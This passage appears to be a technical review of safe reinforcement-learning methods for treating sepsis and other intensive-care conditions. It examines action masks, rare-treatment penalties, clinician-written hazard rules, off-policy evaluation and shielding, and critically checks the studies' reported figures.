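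This reply is convincing for treatments that nobody has tried, and fairly convincing for those with very few records. If three similar patients received an unusual treatment, all three would do well more than one time in five even if the treatment worked only 60% of the time.

However, the threshold is a share of similar patients, not a number of records. In a database of a million similar cases, a treatment that clinicians give 1% of the time would have about 10,000 records, which could be enough to evaluate it. The mask would usually still forbid the treatment, because only about one of the 100 nearest neighbours would have received it. An excellent treatment that only a few specialists use could therefore stay forbidden no matter how much evidence accumulated.

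The reply also doesn't address treatments that are common but harmful. The masking formula doesn't use patient outcomes, so it allows a harmful dose if enough clinicians give it. The records might reveal the harm of a common treatment, and SODA-RL does estimate the value of each finished policy. But sicker patients tend to receive stronger treatment. Unless the 89 variables capture how sick each patient was, this can make a good drug look bad or hide the harm of a poor one. Futoma and colleagues concede that the variables probably don't contain everything a clinician acts on.

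Missing information can also weaken the mask, even when every clinician chooses correctly. Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded values, but doctors at the bedside can see that 30 of them already have too much fluid. Those 30 receive a vasopressor and the other 70 receive a bolus. The mask then allows a bolus for all 100, including the 30 whose doctors deliberately avoided it.

The estimate is also noisy. If clinicians give a treatment to 5% of such patients, a random sample of 100 contains fewer than three treated cases about 12% of the time, so the mask may allow the treatment for one patient and forbid it for an almost identical one. The three cases might be three consecutive hours of the same stay, because the formula counts states rather than patients.

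Futoma and colleagues propose the policies only as a starting point for clinical experts, who could review patient charts and perhaps then run a trial. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) makes such a review part of the method. An action is valid in a state only if clinicians took it in at least 20 sufficiently similar recorded states. This rule can detect that a patient resembles nobody in the data, whereas a fixed set of 100 nearest neighbours always exists, even when none of them is close.

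Zhang and colleagues make recommendations only for states with more than one valid action. They group these states into 33 clusters and reduce the choice to no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. Clinicians could then review the whole policy and judge whether each recommendation made sense or probably came from a hidden difference between patients. The three policies had effective sample sizes of about 1,900 on 3,914 test stays, a much larger share than SODA-RL's. Having fewer decisions and actions probably explains part of the difference. The researchers also capped the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it.

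### Penalizing rare treatments

In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) object to removing rare treatments altogether. They studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 20,954 patients from MIMIC-III. Their model has 750 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward is 100 points if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies.

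Earlier work on the same model deleted rare state-action pairs from the data. Satija and colleagues kept them and added a second reward that subtracts 10 points whenever the policy chooses a pair with fewer than 10 records. This penalty discourages rare pairs but does not forbid them. Survival scores 200 points more than death, so if the two rewards count equally and discounting is ignored, choosing a rare treatment increases the expected total reward when it raises the chance of survival by more than five percentage points.

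Satija and colleagues also define rare differently from SODA-RL. They count how many times clinicians chose a treatment in a given state, while SODA-RL uses the treatment's share of all choices in that state. Suppose a state occurs only ten times in the records and clinicians chose the same treatment nine times. That treatment is rare by Satija and colleagues' count, although it is standard care for those patients. In a state with 10,000 records, a treatment chosen 50 times is not rare by their count, but SODA-RL would normally forbid it because its share is only 0.5%.

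Satija and colleagues combine the penalty with a requirement like the one in the insulin study. With high probability, the new policy must do at least as well as the clinicians on *each* reward, up to a chosen margin. Their main method limits how far the policy may move from the clinicians' policy $\pi_b$ in each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\le B.$$

Here $e(s,a)$ measures the uncertainty about a pair and is larger for pairs with few records. Suppose the budget $B$ is 0.1, and $e$ is 0.05 for two common treatments and 0.5 for a rare one. The policy may then shift all its probability from one common treatment to the other, but at most 0.18 from a common treatment to the rare one.

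A second condition requires the policy's average advantage over the clinicians to be nonnegative in every state, for each reward separately. By the performance-difference lemma, the policy then does at least as well as the clinicians in the model estimated from the records. The guarantee for real patients is weaker, since the policy could do worse than the clinicians by up to $Bv_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $v_{\max}$ is the highest possible value. With $\gamma=0.99$, $v_{\max}=100$ and $B=0.01$, this is 100 points, half the range between certain death and certain survival.

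The table gives the estimated results for patients not used in training. The last column is the total penalty for rare treatments, so lower is better.

| Policy | Survival return | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Trained on survival, no constraints | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| Trained on survival, with constraints | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| Trained on both rewards, no constraints | 87.17 | 2.41 |
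| Trained on both rewards, with constraints | 86.77 | 2.53 |

A return of 97.68 would mean that about 99% of patients survived, compared with about 82% under the clinicians. A gain that large probably comes from an error in the estimate, and the gains in the last two rows are somewhat suspect too. Satija and colleagues warn that their estimates are only a proxy for real performance and that the policies aren't ready for the ICU.

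In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor. The policy trained only on survival recommended a vasopressor in 562 of these states and a large dose in 295. Training with both rewards and the constraints reduced these numbers to 93 and 47. The penalty therefore prevented most of the unusual recommendations but not all, so a hospital that wanted none would still need a mask.

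To test outright removal, Satija and colleagues raised the cut-off to 100 records and deleted every pair below it from the training data. The survival return fell to 11.26, far below the clinicians' 65.95. A penalty at the same cut-off gave 86.75. The cut-off matters, and some uncommon treatments may be important for survival. But deleting records forbids an action and also removes evidence about what happened to those patients. A mask with the same cut-off could keep the records for estimating outcomes, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

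### Keeping the whole course of treatment near the data

A course of treatment can be rare even when each of its steps is common. For example, repeating an ordinary vasopressor dose for three days may bring a patient into a condition that no recorded patient was in, where predictions about the next step are unreliable. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore restricts the states a policy visits as well as its actions.

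They used 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III. Every four hours, the policy uses 13 patient features to choose an amount of fluid and a maximum vasopressor dose, both continuous. The reward is one divided by the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, so it rises as the patient's organs recover.

A classifier called the guardian, $\hat g(s,a)$, gives 0 to pairs inside the region covered by the records and 1 to pairs outside it. The policy must satisfy

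$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h\gamma^h\,\hat g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le\bar c.$$

This is a limit on expected cost, with everything outside the recorded region counted as a hazard. Unlike a mask, it also covers unfamiliar states, but it is not a hard constraint, so the policy may sometimes leave the region.

In the theory, the guardian's region is the smallest set of a certain polynomial form that contains nearly all the recorded pairs. Yan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a policy that meets the limit probably stays inside the true region for a fixed number of steps. They also prove that the policy is then probably safe and close to the best available, if the safety limits include a margin for model errors.

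These results require the probability density of the data to be smooth, to fall off exponentially and to stay above a fixed minimum throughout the region. Yan and colleagues call the last condition strong in general, but reasonable here because a policy should avoid areas with almost no data anyway. The polynomial degree and the share of excluded data must also suit the problem. The results also assume independent samples, and successive readings from one patient violate that assumption.

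The method needs more data than the printed theorem implies. Let $N$ be the number of samples, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the share of recorded pairs the guardian may exclude and the smaller share assumed in the theory. The theorem bounds the probability of a faulty guardian by $e^{-2N^2\Delta}$, but its proof gives $e^{-2N\Delta^2}$ instead. For a failure probability of 5% and $\Delta=0.01$, the first formula requires 13 samples and the second about 15,000. The hospital dataset is large enough for either.

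The bound on the model's error is harder to satisfy. It contains the term $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(Nh^{2n+m})}$, where $\delta$ is a failure probability, $h$ is the width over which the method smooths the data, $n$ is the number of state features and $m$ is the number of treatment quantities. With 13 features and 2 treatments, the exponent is 28. If $h$ is 0.5, then $h^{28}$ is about one in 268 million, so $N$ would have to be in the billions for the term to be small. For data of this size, the theorem gives a reason why the method might work but no useful numerical bound on the error.

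The experiments also used a different guardian because the polynomial version was too slow for large datasets. The replacement estimates how densely the records cover each pair and excludes a chosen share of the least densely covered ones.

Under the same clinical limits, the policy matched the clinicians' choices in 55% of decisions with the guardian, but in only about 4 of every 100,000 without it. With the guardian, estimated mortality was 1.38%, compared with 6.32% under standard care (a 78% reduction), and the reward was 51% higher.

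The policy treated only simulated patients. A simulator predicted each patient's next state from similar recorded cases, and the mortality figure is the share of simulated patients who died before the simulation ended. The policy had trained in the same kind of simulator, built from the same hospital's records, so any error it learned to exploit in training would probably also improve its test results. The comparison with the unguarded policy is more convincing than the 78%, because it shows how far a policy can stray from medical practice when nothing keeps it near the data.

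The guardian didn't improve every method. When Yan and colleagues added it to conservative Q-learning, which already discourages unfamiliar actions, agreement with clinicians rose from 79% to 91%, but estimated mortality also rose, from 4.86% to 5.53%. The restriction could have caused this increase, or the lower figure could have come from parts of the simulator based on little data.

### Limits on a patient's condition

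Yan and colleagues added two limits from clinical guidelines. Oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, should be at least 92%, and urine output should be at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour. These limits matter because clinicians' records may contain unsafe treatment, which the guardian would accept as familiar. In the simulations, the limits reduced the number of unsafe states even without the guardian. The full method reduced low urine output more than any other method tested and came second for low oxygen.

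A program can always forbid a dose by giving it a probability of zero, but it can't rule out low oxygen, because a patient may arrive with it or develop it even under the best available care. Yan and colleagues therefore limit the expected cumulative cost. Because this is an average, a policy can stay within the limit even if a few patients have low oxygen for many hours.

The limit also applies to the patient's condition rather than to specific treatments, so a very large fluid dose remains available if the model predicts that oxygen and urine output will stay acceptable. The protection therefore depends on that prediction. A rule against the dose, like those clinicians have written for sepsis, needs no such prediction. But the limit can count against a harmful combination of treatments that nobody thought to forbid, provided that the harm affects oxygen or urine output.

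### Learning only from safe behaviour

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* applies a similar idea to training. The program learns only from experience collected by a behaviour policy that is assumed to stay within a safe set of states. This policy can follow hand-written rules or imitate a dataset that contains no unsafe states. It doesn't have to perform very well, but it must vary its actions enough for the program to learn which work best.

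The finished policy combines the behaviour policy with the learned action values:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}\tilde\pi_b(a'\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the learned policy closer to the behaviour policy. The tilde marks a smoothed version of the behaviour policy, which gives every action a small positive probability so that the calculations stay well defined. The smoothed version appears only in these calculations and never chooses actions during training.

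Because of the smoothing, the formula forbids nothing outright. In the bedtime insulin example, suppose the behaviour policy never gives the large dose, but smoothing gives it a probability of 0.01, leaving 0.592 for the small dose and 0.398 for no dose. If the estimated values are 10, 8 and 5 respectively, the final policy gives the large dose about 11% of the time when $\lambda$ is 1 and 48% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.5. The value of 10 would have to be a guess, since training never included the large dose. The method also discourages such overestimates during training, but a mask would rule out the dose whatever its estimated value.

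The 2026 paper also states that a behaviour policy learned from data "does not strictly guarantee safety during rollouts", because a network that imitates safe records may still give some probability to actions that lead outside those records. With such a policy, the program trains only on the recorded data and uses the imitating network as a guide, without letting it act.

The tests covered two small standard problems, crossing a frozen lake and balancing a pole on a cart. The method learned good policies in most settings. But with continuous actions and a behaviour policy learned from data, the policies it learned were too cautious and performed poorly.

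In intensive care, the first difficulty would be obtaining a safe dataset. Hospital records include patients who died and many who passed through dangerous states before recovering, so someone would have to mark the unsafe states before the program could learn from the rest. A shield could also use those labels to compute the forbidden actions directly.

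## Four sepsis hazards written by clinicians

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) had expert clinicians write rules describing treatments they considered dangerous in sepsis. The researchers then used these rules to check the decisions of a program called the AI Clinician and those of the doctors whose records it had learned from. In two of the four situations the rules describe, the doctors had done the dangerous thing more than half the time. A mask taken from hospital records would allow these actions, because it allows whatever clinicians commonly do.

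### A program without safety rules

In 2018, a laboratory at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a program that suggests how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor to give a patient with sepsis. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III. For each 4-hour block of a stay, it sorts the patient into one of 750 states and suggests one of five levels of each drug, which makes 25 possible actions. The original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care.

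Nothing in this design ruled out an obviously dangerous dose. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the safety researcher Yan Jia identified this gap while applying Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Engineers using this method list the ways a whole system could harm someone and turn them into requirements for the machine-learning part. They then test the model against the requirements and revise it. The York account compares the missing rules to letting a self-driving car reverse into a wall. Preventing that removes one clear danger, though it doesn't make the car safe everywhere.

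The rules were hard to write because doctors don't agree on the best treatment for sepsis, and no simulator is accurate enough to find the safe limits by trial. The clinicians therefore concentrated on doses of either drug that were far too low or far too high. They refined the definitions over several rounds and could use only measurements in the records.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Flagged treatment | Decisions in this condition | Clinicians gave the flagged treatment |
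|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.9%) |
| D | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, fluid balance above 10 litres | Fluid above 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

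Pressures are in mmHg. Central venous pressure, the pressure in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how full the circulation is. Scenario B's condition covers 12.1% of the 984,269 decision points in the records, and scenario C's covers less than 0.1%.

Each row defines a hazard set with strict cutoffs. A patient with a pressure of 54 who gets 20 mL of fluid an hour and no vasopressor falls under scenario A, but would not if the pressure were 55 or the fluid were 21 mL an hour.

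The original AI Clinician chose the flagged treatment less often than the doctors did in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C, the difference was not statistically significant. Because medicine has no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds. Their significance test treats decisions as independent, but consecutive decisions for one patient tend to be alike, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are.

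### A penalty of 30 points

Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with an extra penalty of 30 points for every decision that met one of the four descriptions. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy.

| Who decided | Flagged decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
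| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

(The four scenarios add up to 22,489 for the clinicians, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may fall under two scenarios, or one of the figures may be a misprint.)

The retrained program made 12% fewer flagged decisions than the clinicians, but the original program already made about 7% fewer. The penalty removed 1,150 of the original program's flagged decisions and left 94% in place, whereas a mask would have removed them all.

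The small effect may be partly due to the size of the penalty. With the rewards in Satija and colleagues' sepsis model, a flagged treatment would still be worth choosing if it seemed to raise the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. When a treatment appears in few hospital records, its estimated benefit can easily be wrong by that much.

The 750 states probably weakened the penalty further, because a state can contain patients on both sides of a threshold. If a third of the untreated patients in one state had a pressure below 55, the average penalty for giving no treatment there would be only 10 points. The program also suggests the same dose to everyone in a state, whether their pressure is 54 or 58, so a hard constraint would have to check each patient's measurements after the program suggests a dose and before a doctor sees it.

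The retrained policy recommended more low doses of vasopressor. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting cases of untreated low blood pressure. This may well be an improvement, but *any* vasopressor dose avoids scenario A, so the policy could escape the penalty with a dose too small to help. A mask with these thresholds would have the same weakness.

### Did the safer policy perform worse?

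Festor and colleagues conclude that safety improved without much loss of performance. Their off-policy evaluation gave a median value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians.

The drop from 99.5 to 90 does not measure the harm or benefit to patients, because the two policies were playing for different rewards. The retrained policy's score includes its penalties. If it makes $n$ flagged decisions per patient on average, then, ignoring discounting,

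$$99.5-90=\text{lost survival reward}+30\,n.$$

The total penalty depends on the number of decisions per patient. Sepsis studies often cover about three days. *medR* (2026), for example, uses records from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after it, or 18 four-hour blocks. A policy that makes a flagged decision in 1.92% of blocks would make about 0.35 of them per patient and lose 10.4 points. That is more than the whole drop, so the penalties alone could explain it, and the retrained policy might save as many lives as the original. If the policy made fewer flagged decisions per patient, part of the drop would have to come from lower survival.

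Scoring both policies with the original reward would separate the two effects. Festor and colleagues recognize that the harsher reward was bound to lower the estimate, but point out that the retrained policy still scored far above the clinicians, whose score included no penalties.

If the AI Clinician's rewards ran from −100 to 100, the estimates in that comparison are implausible. A value of 0 would mean that half of the clinicians' patients died, and 99.5 would mean that almost none of the program's patients did. Satija and colleagues, also using MIMIC-III, estimated about 65 for clinicians on such a scale. The penalty may have caused no substantial loss, but these estimates don't establish that.

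### When doctors do what experts forbid

In scenario A, the clinicians gave little or no treatment for very low blood pressure at 15,630 of 29,089 decision points. Either they were often wrong, the rule is wrong for many of these patients, or the records omit the reasons that justified their decisions.

Festor and colleagues looked for patterns in these decisions. For each scenario, they trained a model to predict from a patient's measurements whether the clinician would choose the flagged treatment. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to find which measurements mattered most.

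In scenario A, clinicians were more likely to withhold treatment from patients with a low SOFA score, low lactate, no sedation and little fluid so far. Lactate rises when tissues get too little oxygen, so these patients were doing fairly well apart from their low blood pressure, which their doctors may have decided to tolerate. For such patients, a blood pressure threshold of 55 with no other condition is probably too crude.

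Scenario C looks more like error. The untreated patients again had low SOFA scores, but they also had a low fluid balance and passed little urine, which suggests they did need fluid.

In scenario B, sicker patients were more likely to receive the maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues suggest that some had needed the dose earlier and nobody had reduced it since. In scenario D, doctors more often gave large amounts of fluid to overloaded patients who passed little urine. This common response may not help the kidneys and may do harm. If the clinicians who wrote the rules are right, a policy that imitates ordinary practice will copy this mistake.

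These explanations are hypotheses, because the analysis shows which patients received the flagged treatments but not why doctors chose them. Festor and colleagues also did not compare the outcomes of flagged and unflagged decisions, because off-policy evaluation is difficult.

The missing reasons may include end-of-life care. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but they expect that some dying patients remained in the data. Doctors may have deliberately left these patients' low blood pressure untreated. After some brain haemorrhages, doctors may also use vasopressors to keep blood pressure abnormally high, which looks like a violation of scenario B. A strict ban would block this intended treatment unless the program also knew the diagnosis.

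Dividing the records into time blocks could also create false alarms. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined cases in intensive care where a nurse or doctor measured glucose and then adjusted an insulin infusion within the same block. Because the program matches each action with measurements from the previous block, in over 70% of these cases the adjustment appeared to come before the measurement that had prompted it.

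Low blood pressure could produce a similar error. Suppose a patient's pressure falls at 9:50, a doctor gives fluid at 10:00, and the pressure recovers. If the time blocks start at 8:00 and 12:00, the program may match the low pressure with the treatment after noon, when the patient no longer needed any, making the doctor's prompt response look like neglect. Frost and colleagues did not test this in sepsis, so the number of such cases in scenario A is unknown.

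Doctors do seem to agree about clear cases. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes six simulated sepsis patients, with treatment recommendations that three doctors had designed to be safe or unsafe. When other doctors judged these recommendations, they agreed with the designers 93% of the time. But the designed cases included everything a doctor needed to judge them, and a row of hospital data may leave some of that information out.

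Expert rules and rules taken from records can therefore contradict each other. Futoma and colleagues' mask forbids treatments that about 3% or fewer of similar patients received. On these averages, it would forbid the flagged treatment in scenario B, where the experts agree, and allow it in scenario A, where they object. Neither source is reliable enough to settle every case. The charts on which they disagree are good ones for clinicians to review before anyone turns the rules into a hard constraint.

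### What a strict ban does to the evaluation

Frequent disagreement also makes a strict ban harder to evaluate. In importance sampling, a patient's weight is a product over all decisions, so it is zero if the new policy gives even one recorded treatment zero probability. The patient's survival or death then contributes nothing to the estimate.

Suppose clinicians have a 2.2% chance of choosing a flagged treatment at each of 18 decisions, independently. The share of patients with no flagged treatment is

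$$0.978^{18}\approx0.67.$$

A third of the records therefore get zero weight. If the new policy otherwise copied the clinicians exactly, the remaining weights would all be equal and the effective sample size would be two thirds of the number of patients. With hourly decisions over the same 72 hours, only about 20% of the records would have nonzero weight.

Real flagged decisions are not independent. Low blood pressure can last for hours, so the same patient may account for several of them, and fewer than a third of the records might drop out. But the losses would be concentrated among the patients the rule is meant to protect. If a patient has very low pressure in six blocks, and clinicians withhold treatment in each with a probability of 53.7%, only $0.463^6$, or about 1%, of such records would contain no flagged decision.

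Zero weights make the estimate depend on fewer patients, but they do not bias it by themselves, provided that clinicians sometimes chose every treatment the new policy might choose. Even without a ban, a policy that recommends a single dose at each decision gives zero weight to every record in which a clinician chose something else at least once. If it agreed with clinicians at 70% of decisions, only about 0.2% of 18-step records would have a nonzero weight.

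A penalized policy that keeps a small probability for flagged treatments avoids weights of exactly zero, but the weights can still be tiny. Another option is to fit a model of how patients respond and use it to estimate the policy's value. This uses every recorded step, including those with flagged treatments, but any error in the model affects the estimate.

### A hazard that depends on the previous dose

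All four scenarios can be checked from a patient's current condition and the proposed treatment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) studied a danger that also depends on the previous dose. Noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, loses half its concentration in the body within seconds or minutes. A sudden drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden rise can push it too high or disturb the heart rhythm. Clinicians therefore change the dose gradually.

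Jia and colleagues started from an earlier deep Q-network for sepsis with five vasopressor levels, whose median doses were 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min. They counted a jump between the lowest and highest levels as dangerous. The learned policy recommended at least one such jump between consecutive steps for 35% of the 2,160 test patients, whereas the clinicians had made one for 2.6%.

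The highest dose may be right for a patient who is already close to it and dangerous for one who has had none. If the state does not include the previous dose, the program can't distinguish these patients, and nobody can write the hazard as a set of state-action pairs. Jia and colleagues added a feature to the state for the change from the previous dose, so that the hazard again depends only on the current state and action.

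They also added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\lambda_2\max\big(|V_{\text{change}}|-0.75,\ 0\big).$$

Here $V_{\text{change}}$ is the recommended dose minus the previous dose, and $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty. A jump from 0 to 0.786 exceeds the limit by 0.036. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is 0.746, which is just under the limit, so it incurs no penalty.

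As written, this term should have little effect on training. The network recommends the dose with the highest estimated value, and that choice changes only in jumps as the parameters change. Between jumps the term is constant, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't affect ordinary gradient descent. The extra feature may account for most of the effect, or the program may have calculated the term differently from the formula. Jia and colleagues added the term and the feature together, so their results can't separate the two effects.

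| Policy | Patients with a dangerous jump | Time on vasopressors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.6% | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original | 35% | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified | 7.9% | 24% | 8.07 |

The modified policy reduced the number of patients with a dangerous jump by 77.5%, but lost about three quarters of the original policy's estimated advantage over the clinicians. This comparison isolates the performance lost to the safety constraint better than the AI Clinician figures do, because the new term was in the loss function and the reward stayed the same. The estimates still depend on a fitted model of the patients. Some of the original policy's advantage may have come from errors in that model, and losing that part would not make real patients worse off.

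Jia and colleagues also checked how mortality varied with the gap between the recommended and actual doses. Mortality was lowest where the two doses matched, which the researchers took as a sign that the policy was sound. But the original policy passed the same test, even though it recommended dangerous jumps in dose for a third of the patients.

If the state had included the previous dose, a mask could have ruled out the jumps completely, but it would have to be compatible with the other rules. Suppose a hospital forbids any change above 0.5, and a patient receiving 0.786 now has a blood pressure of 100. Scenario B forbids keeping the dose, and dropping to the next level, 0.27, is a change of 0.516, so every vasopressor dose is forbidden. Finer dose levels would solve this conflict, but someone has to look for such conflicts before the program is used.

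### From a list of hazards to a safety case

The 2020 study dealt with one hazard. Jia, Lawton and colleagues searched more systematically in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021). Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant went through the treatment process using prompts such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect". They found six vasopressor hazards: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a delay and a sudden change of dose. They left out giving vasopressors too early because doctors were still studying whether early treatment helps.

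The team listed 19 possible causes for the sudden change alone. Some, such as a kinked tube or a nurse's calculation error, involve no fault in the program. Masking the program's output would not prevent these, so the analysis also covers pump alarms, training and staff checks.

The resulting requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be "close to clinician practice". Jia and colleagues judged that the modified policy met this requirement, although it still made large jumps for 8% of patients, more than twice the clinicians' 3%. The requirement sets no number for "close". Unlike the four scenarios, it also treats clinicians' behaviour as the safe standard. This is reasonable for dose changes, because gradual adjustment is accepted practice and the clinicians mostly followed it.

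In the proposed workflow, a doctor first chooses a dose, then sees the program's recommendation and makes the final decision. This lets researchers measure how much the program influences the doctor, and it lets the doctor reject a bad recommendation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this safeguard in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. Of the clinicians, 92% rejected unsafe recommendations, but 29% also rejected safe ones. A doctor's review therefore catches most obvious errors, at least when the doctor knows researchers are watching, but it is not a hard constraint.

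### Sepsis studies in 2025 and 2026

Recent sepsis programs still mostly discourage dangerous treatments rather than forbid them. *Delphi*, a system that Tao, Qin and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, turns clinical guidelines into rules with adjustable weights. One example rule recommends a medium vasopressor dose when blood pressure is low and lactate is high. For a patient with a pressure of 55 and a lactate of 3.8, the two conditions hold to degrees of about 0.9 and 0.7. The program multiplies these two values and the rule's learned weight, say 0.8, to get a support of about 0.5 for that dose.

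This avoids the sharp cutoffs of the four scenarios, since a patient at 54 and one at 56 get almost the same score. But the program then combines the rules with a neural network's value estimates, so a high enough estimate could outweigh a guideline. When Tao and colleagues removed the rules, one estimate of the policy's value fell from 1.29 to 0.71. They did not report how often the program broke a guideline with and without the rules, which would have tested safety more directly.

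Eight intensive-care doctors also rated the treatment of 50 patients without being told who had chosen it. They gave Delphi an average of 5.01 out of 7 for safety, against 4.54 for the original clinicians. These ratings are useful because they don't depend on off-policy evaluation. But they measure how safe a treatment looks to a doctor, and Delphi's written explanations may have made its choices look safer.

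*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) stays close to clinical practice in another way. A language model trained on clinicians' decisions proposes several treatments, and a separate network picks the one with the highest estimated long-term value. The policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300).

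The method has no mask, so the program can still choose an unusual treatment if it appears among the proposals. A treatment with a probability of 2% has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in eight proposals, and the program may select it if the second network overestimates its value. Expert rules like the four scenarios could remove such a treatment from the proposals before the program chooses.

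Other work sets the limit on the patient's condition. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a sepsis simulator that reports treatment success and safety separately, with lactate as the safety measure. This avoids the confusion over the AI Clinician's 99.5 and 90. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets a lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L. Both follow the patient in continuous time, because lactate can rise above the limit and fall back between two decisions without appearing in either measurement.

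*ABC’S of AI* describes a 2025 study by Kalitmouttou and colleagues of when to start vasopressin, another vasopressor, in more than 14,000 patients. The study projected that following the program's timing would reduce the odds of death by 19%. This estimate comes from past records, not from treating patients according to the program.

Frost and colleagues give a reason to distrust such estimates when the records are in fixed time blocks. They trained programs on data from 30 simulated patients with diabetes, then let them treat patients in the same simulator. Every program trained on 4-hour blocks did worse than the policy that had produced the data. An evaluation using the same kind of blocks had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times higher than the programs achieved. The results may differ for sepsis, but 4-hour blocks are standard in sepsis studies too. Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50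 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 relied only on past records, and three tested their programs in a prospective trial with people.

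## Computing forbidden actions from labelled unsafe states

The sepsis rules list treatments that are wrong for a patient in a given condition. Other actions look harmless at the time but lead to a state where no safe action remains. Experts may find such actions hard to list, but they can usually say which outcomes are unacceptable, such as a crash, an overflowing tank or a death. An algorithm can then work backwards from those outcomes and add to the hazard set the earlier actions that make them unavoidable or too likely.

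### Safe now, or able to stay safe

Suppose a car is driving along a road that ends at a cliff. Each second, the driver either keeps the current speed or reduces it by 1 metre per second, and the car then travels for one second at the new speed. At 3 metres per second, the car needs 3 metres to stop, because it travels 2 metres in the first second of braking and 1 metre in the next. If only 2 metres remain, the car is still on the road, but it will go over the edge whatever the driver does.

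The mistake happened a second earlier, with 5 metres left. Braking then would have slowed the car to 2 metres per second with 3 metres to go, which is enough room to stop. The driver stayed at 3 metres per second instead. A rule that forbids only driving straight off the edge would allow this, and two seconds later the driver would have no allowed action left.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes two sets of states. The *safe set* contains every state that meets the constraints now. The *feasible set* of a policy contains the states from which that policy will keep meeting them with probability one. A driver who brakes late has a smaller feasible set than one who brakes early. To decide which actions to forbid, an algorithm needs the set $W$ of states from which at least one policy can stay safe.

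The algorithm starts with all states that the experts have not labelled unsafe. It removes every state in which each action might lead outside the set. This may leave other states without a safe action, so it repeats the step until nothing changes. The hazard set is then

$$H=\{(s,a): s\in W \text{ and some possible next state lies outside } W\}.$$

In the car example, the first pass removes the state where the car is moving at 2 metres per second with no road left. The second pass removes the state where it is moving at 3 metres per second with 2 metres left. The action of keeping that speed with 5 metres left then belongs to $H$.

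Masking requires an allowed action in every state, and every state in $W$ has one because the algorithm removes any state that does not. The Atari overseers did not need this calculation because their catastrophes were locally avoidable.

### Shields and the safety game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced this kind of calculation to reinforcement learning. Its *shield* computes the allowed actions from a safety requirement and restricts the agent to them during and after training.

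The requirement is a formula in temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences of events. It can require that a tank never overflow, or that a valve stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The algorithm also needs an abstract model of the environment, which lists what might happen after each action but gives no probabilities. This model can omit anything irrelevant to safety but must include every relevant event that could occur.

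The algorithm combines the requirement and the model into a *safety game*. At each turn, the environment produces any observation the model permits, then the program chooses an action. The program wins if it never breaks the requirement. It must win against every sequence of observations, so an accident counts against an action however unlikely it is. The states from which the program can always win form the set $W$, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the winning region.

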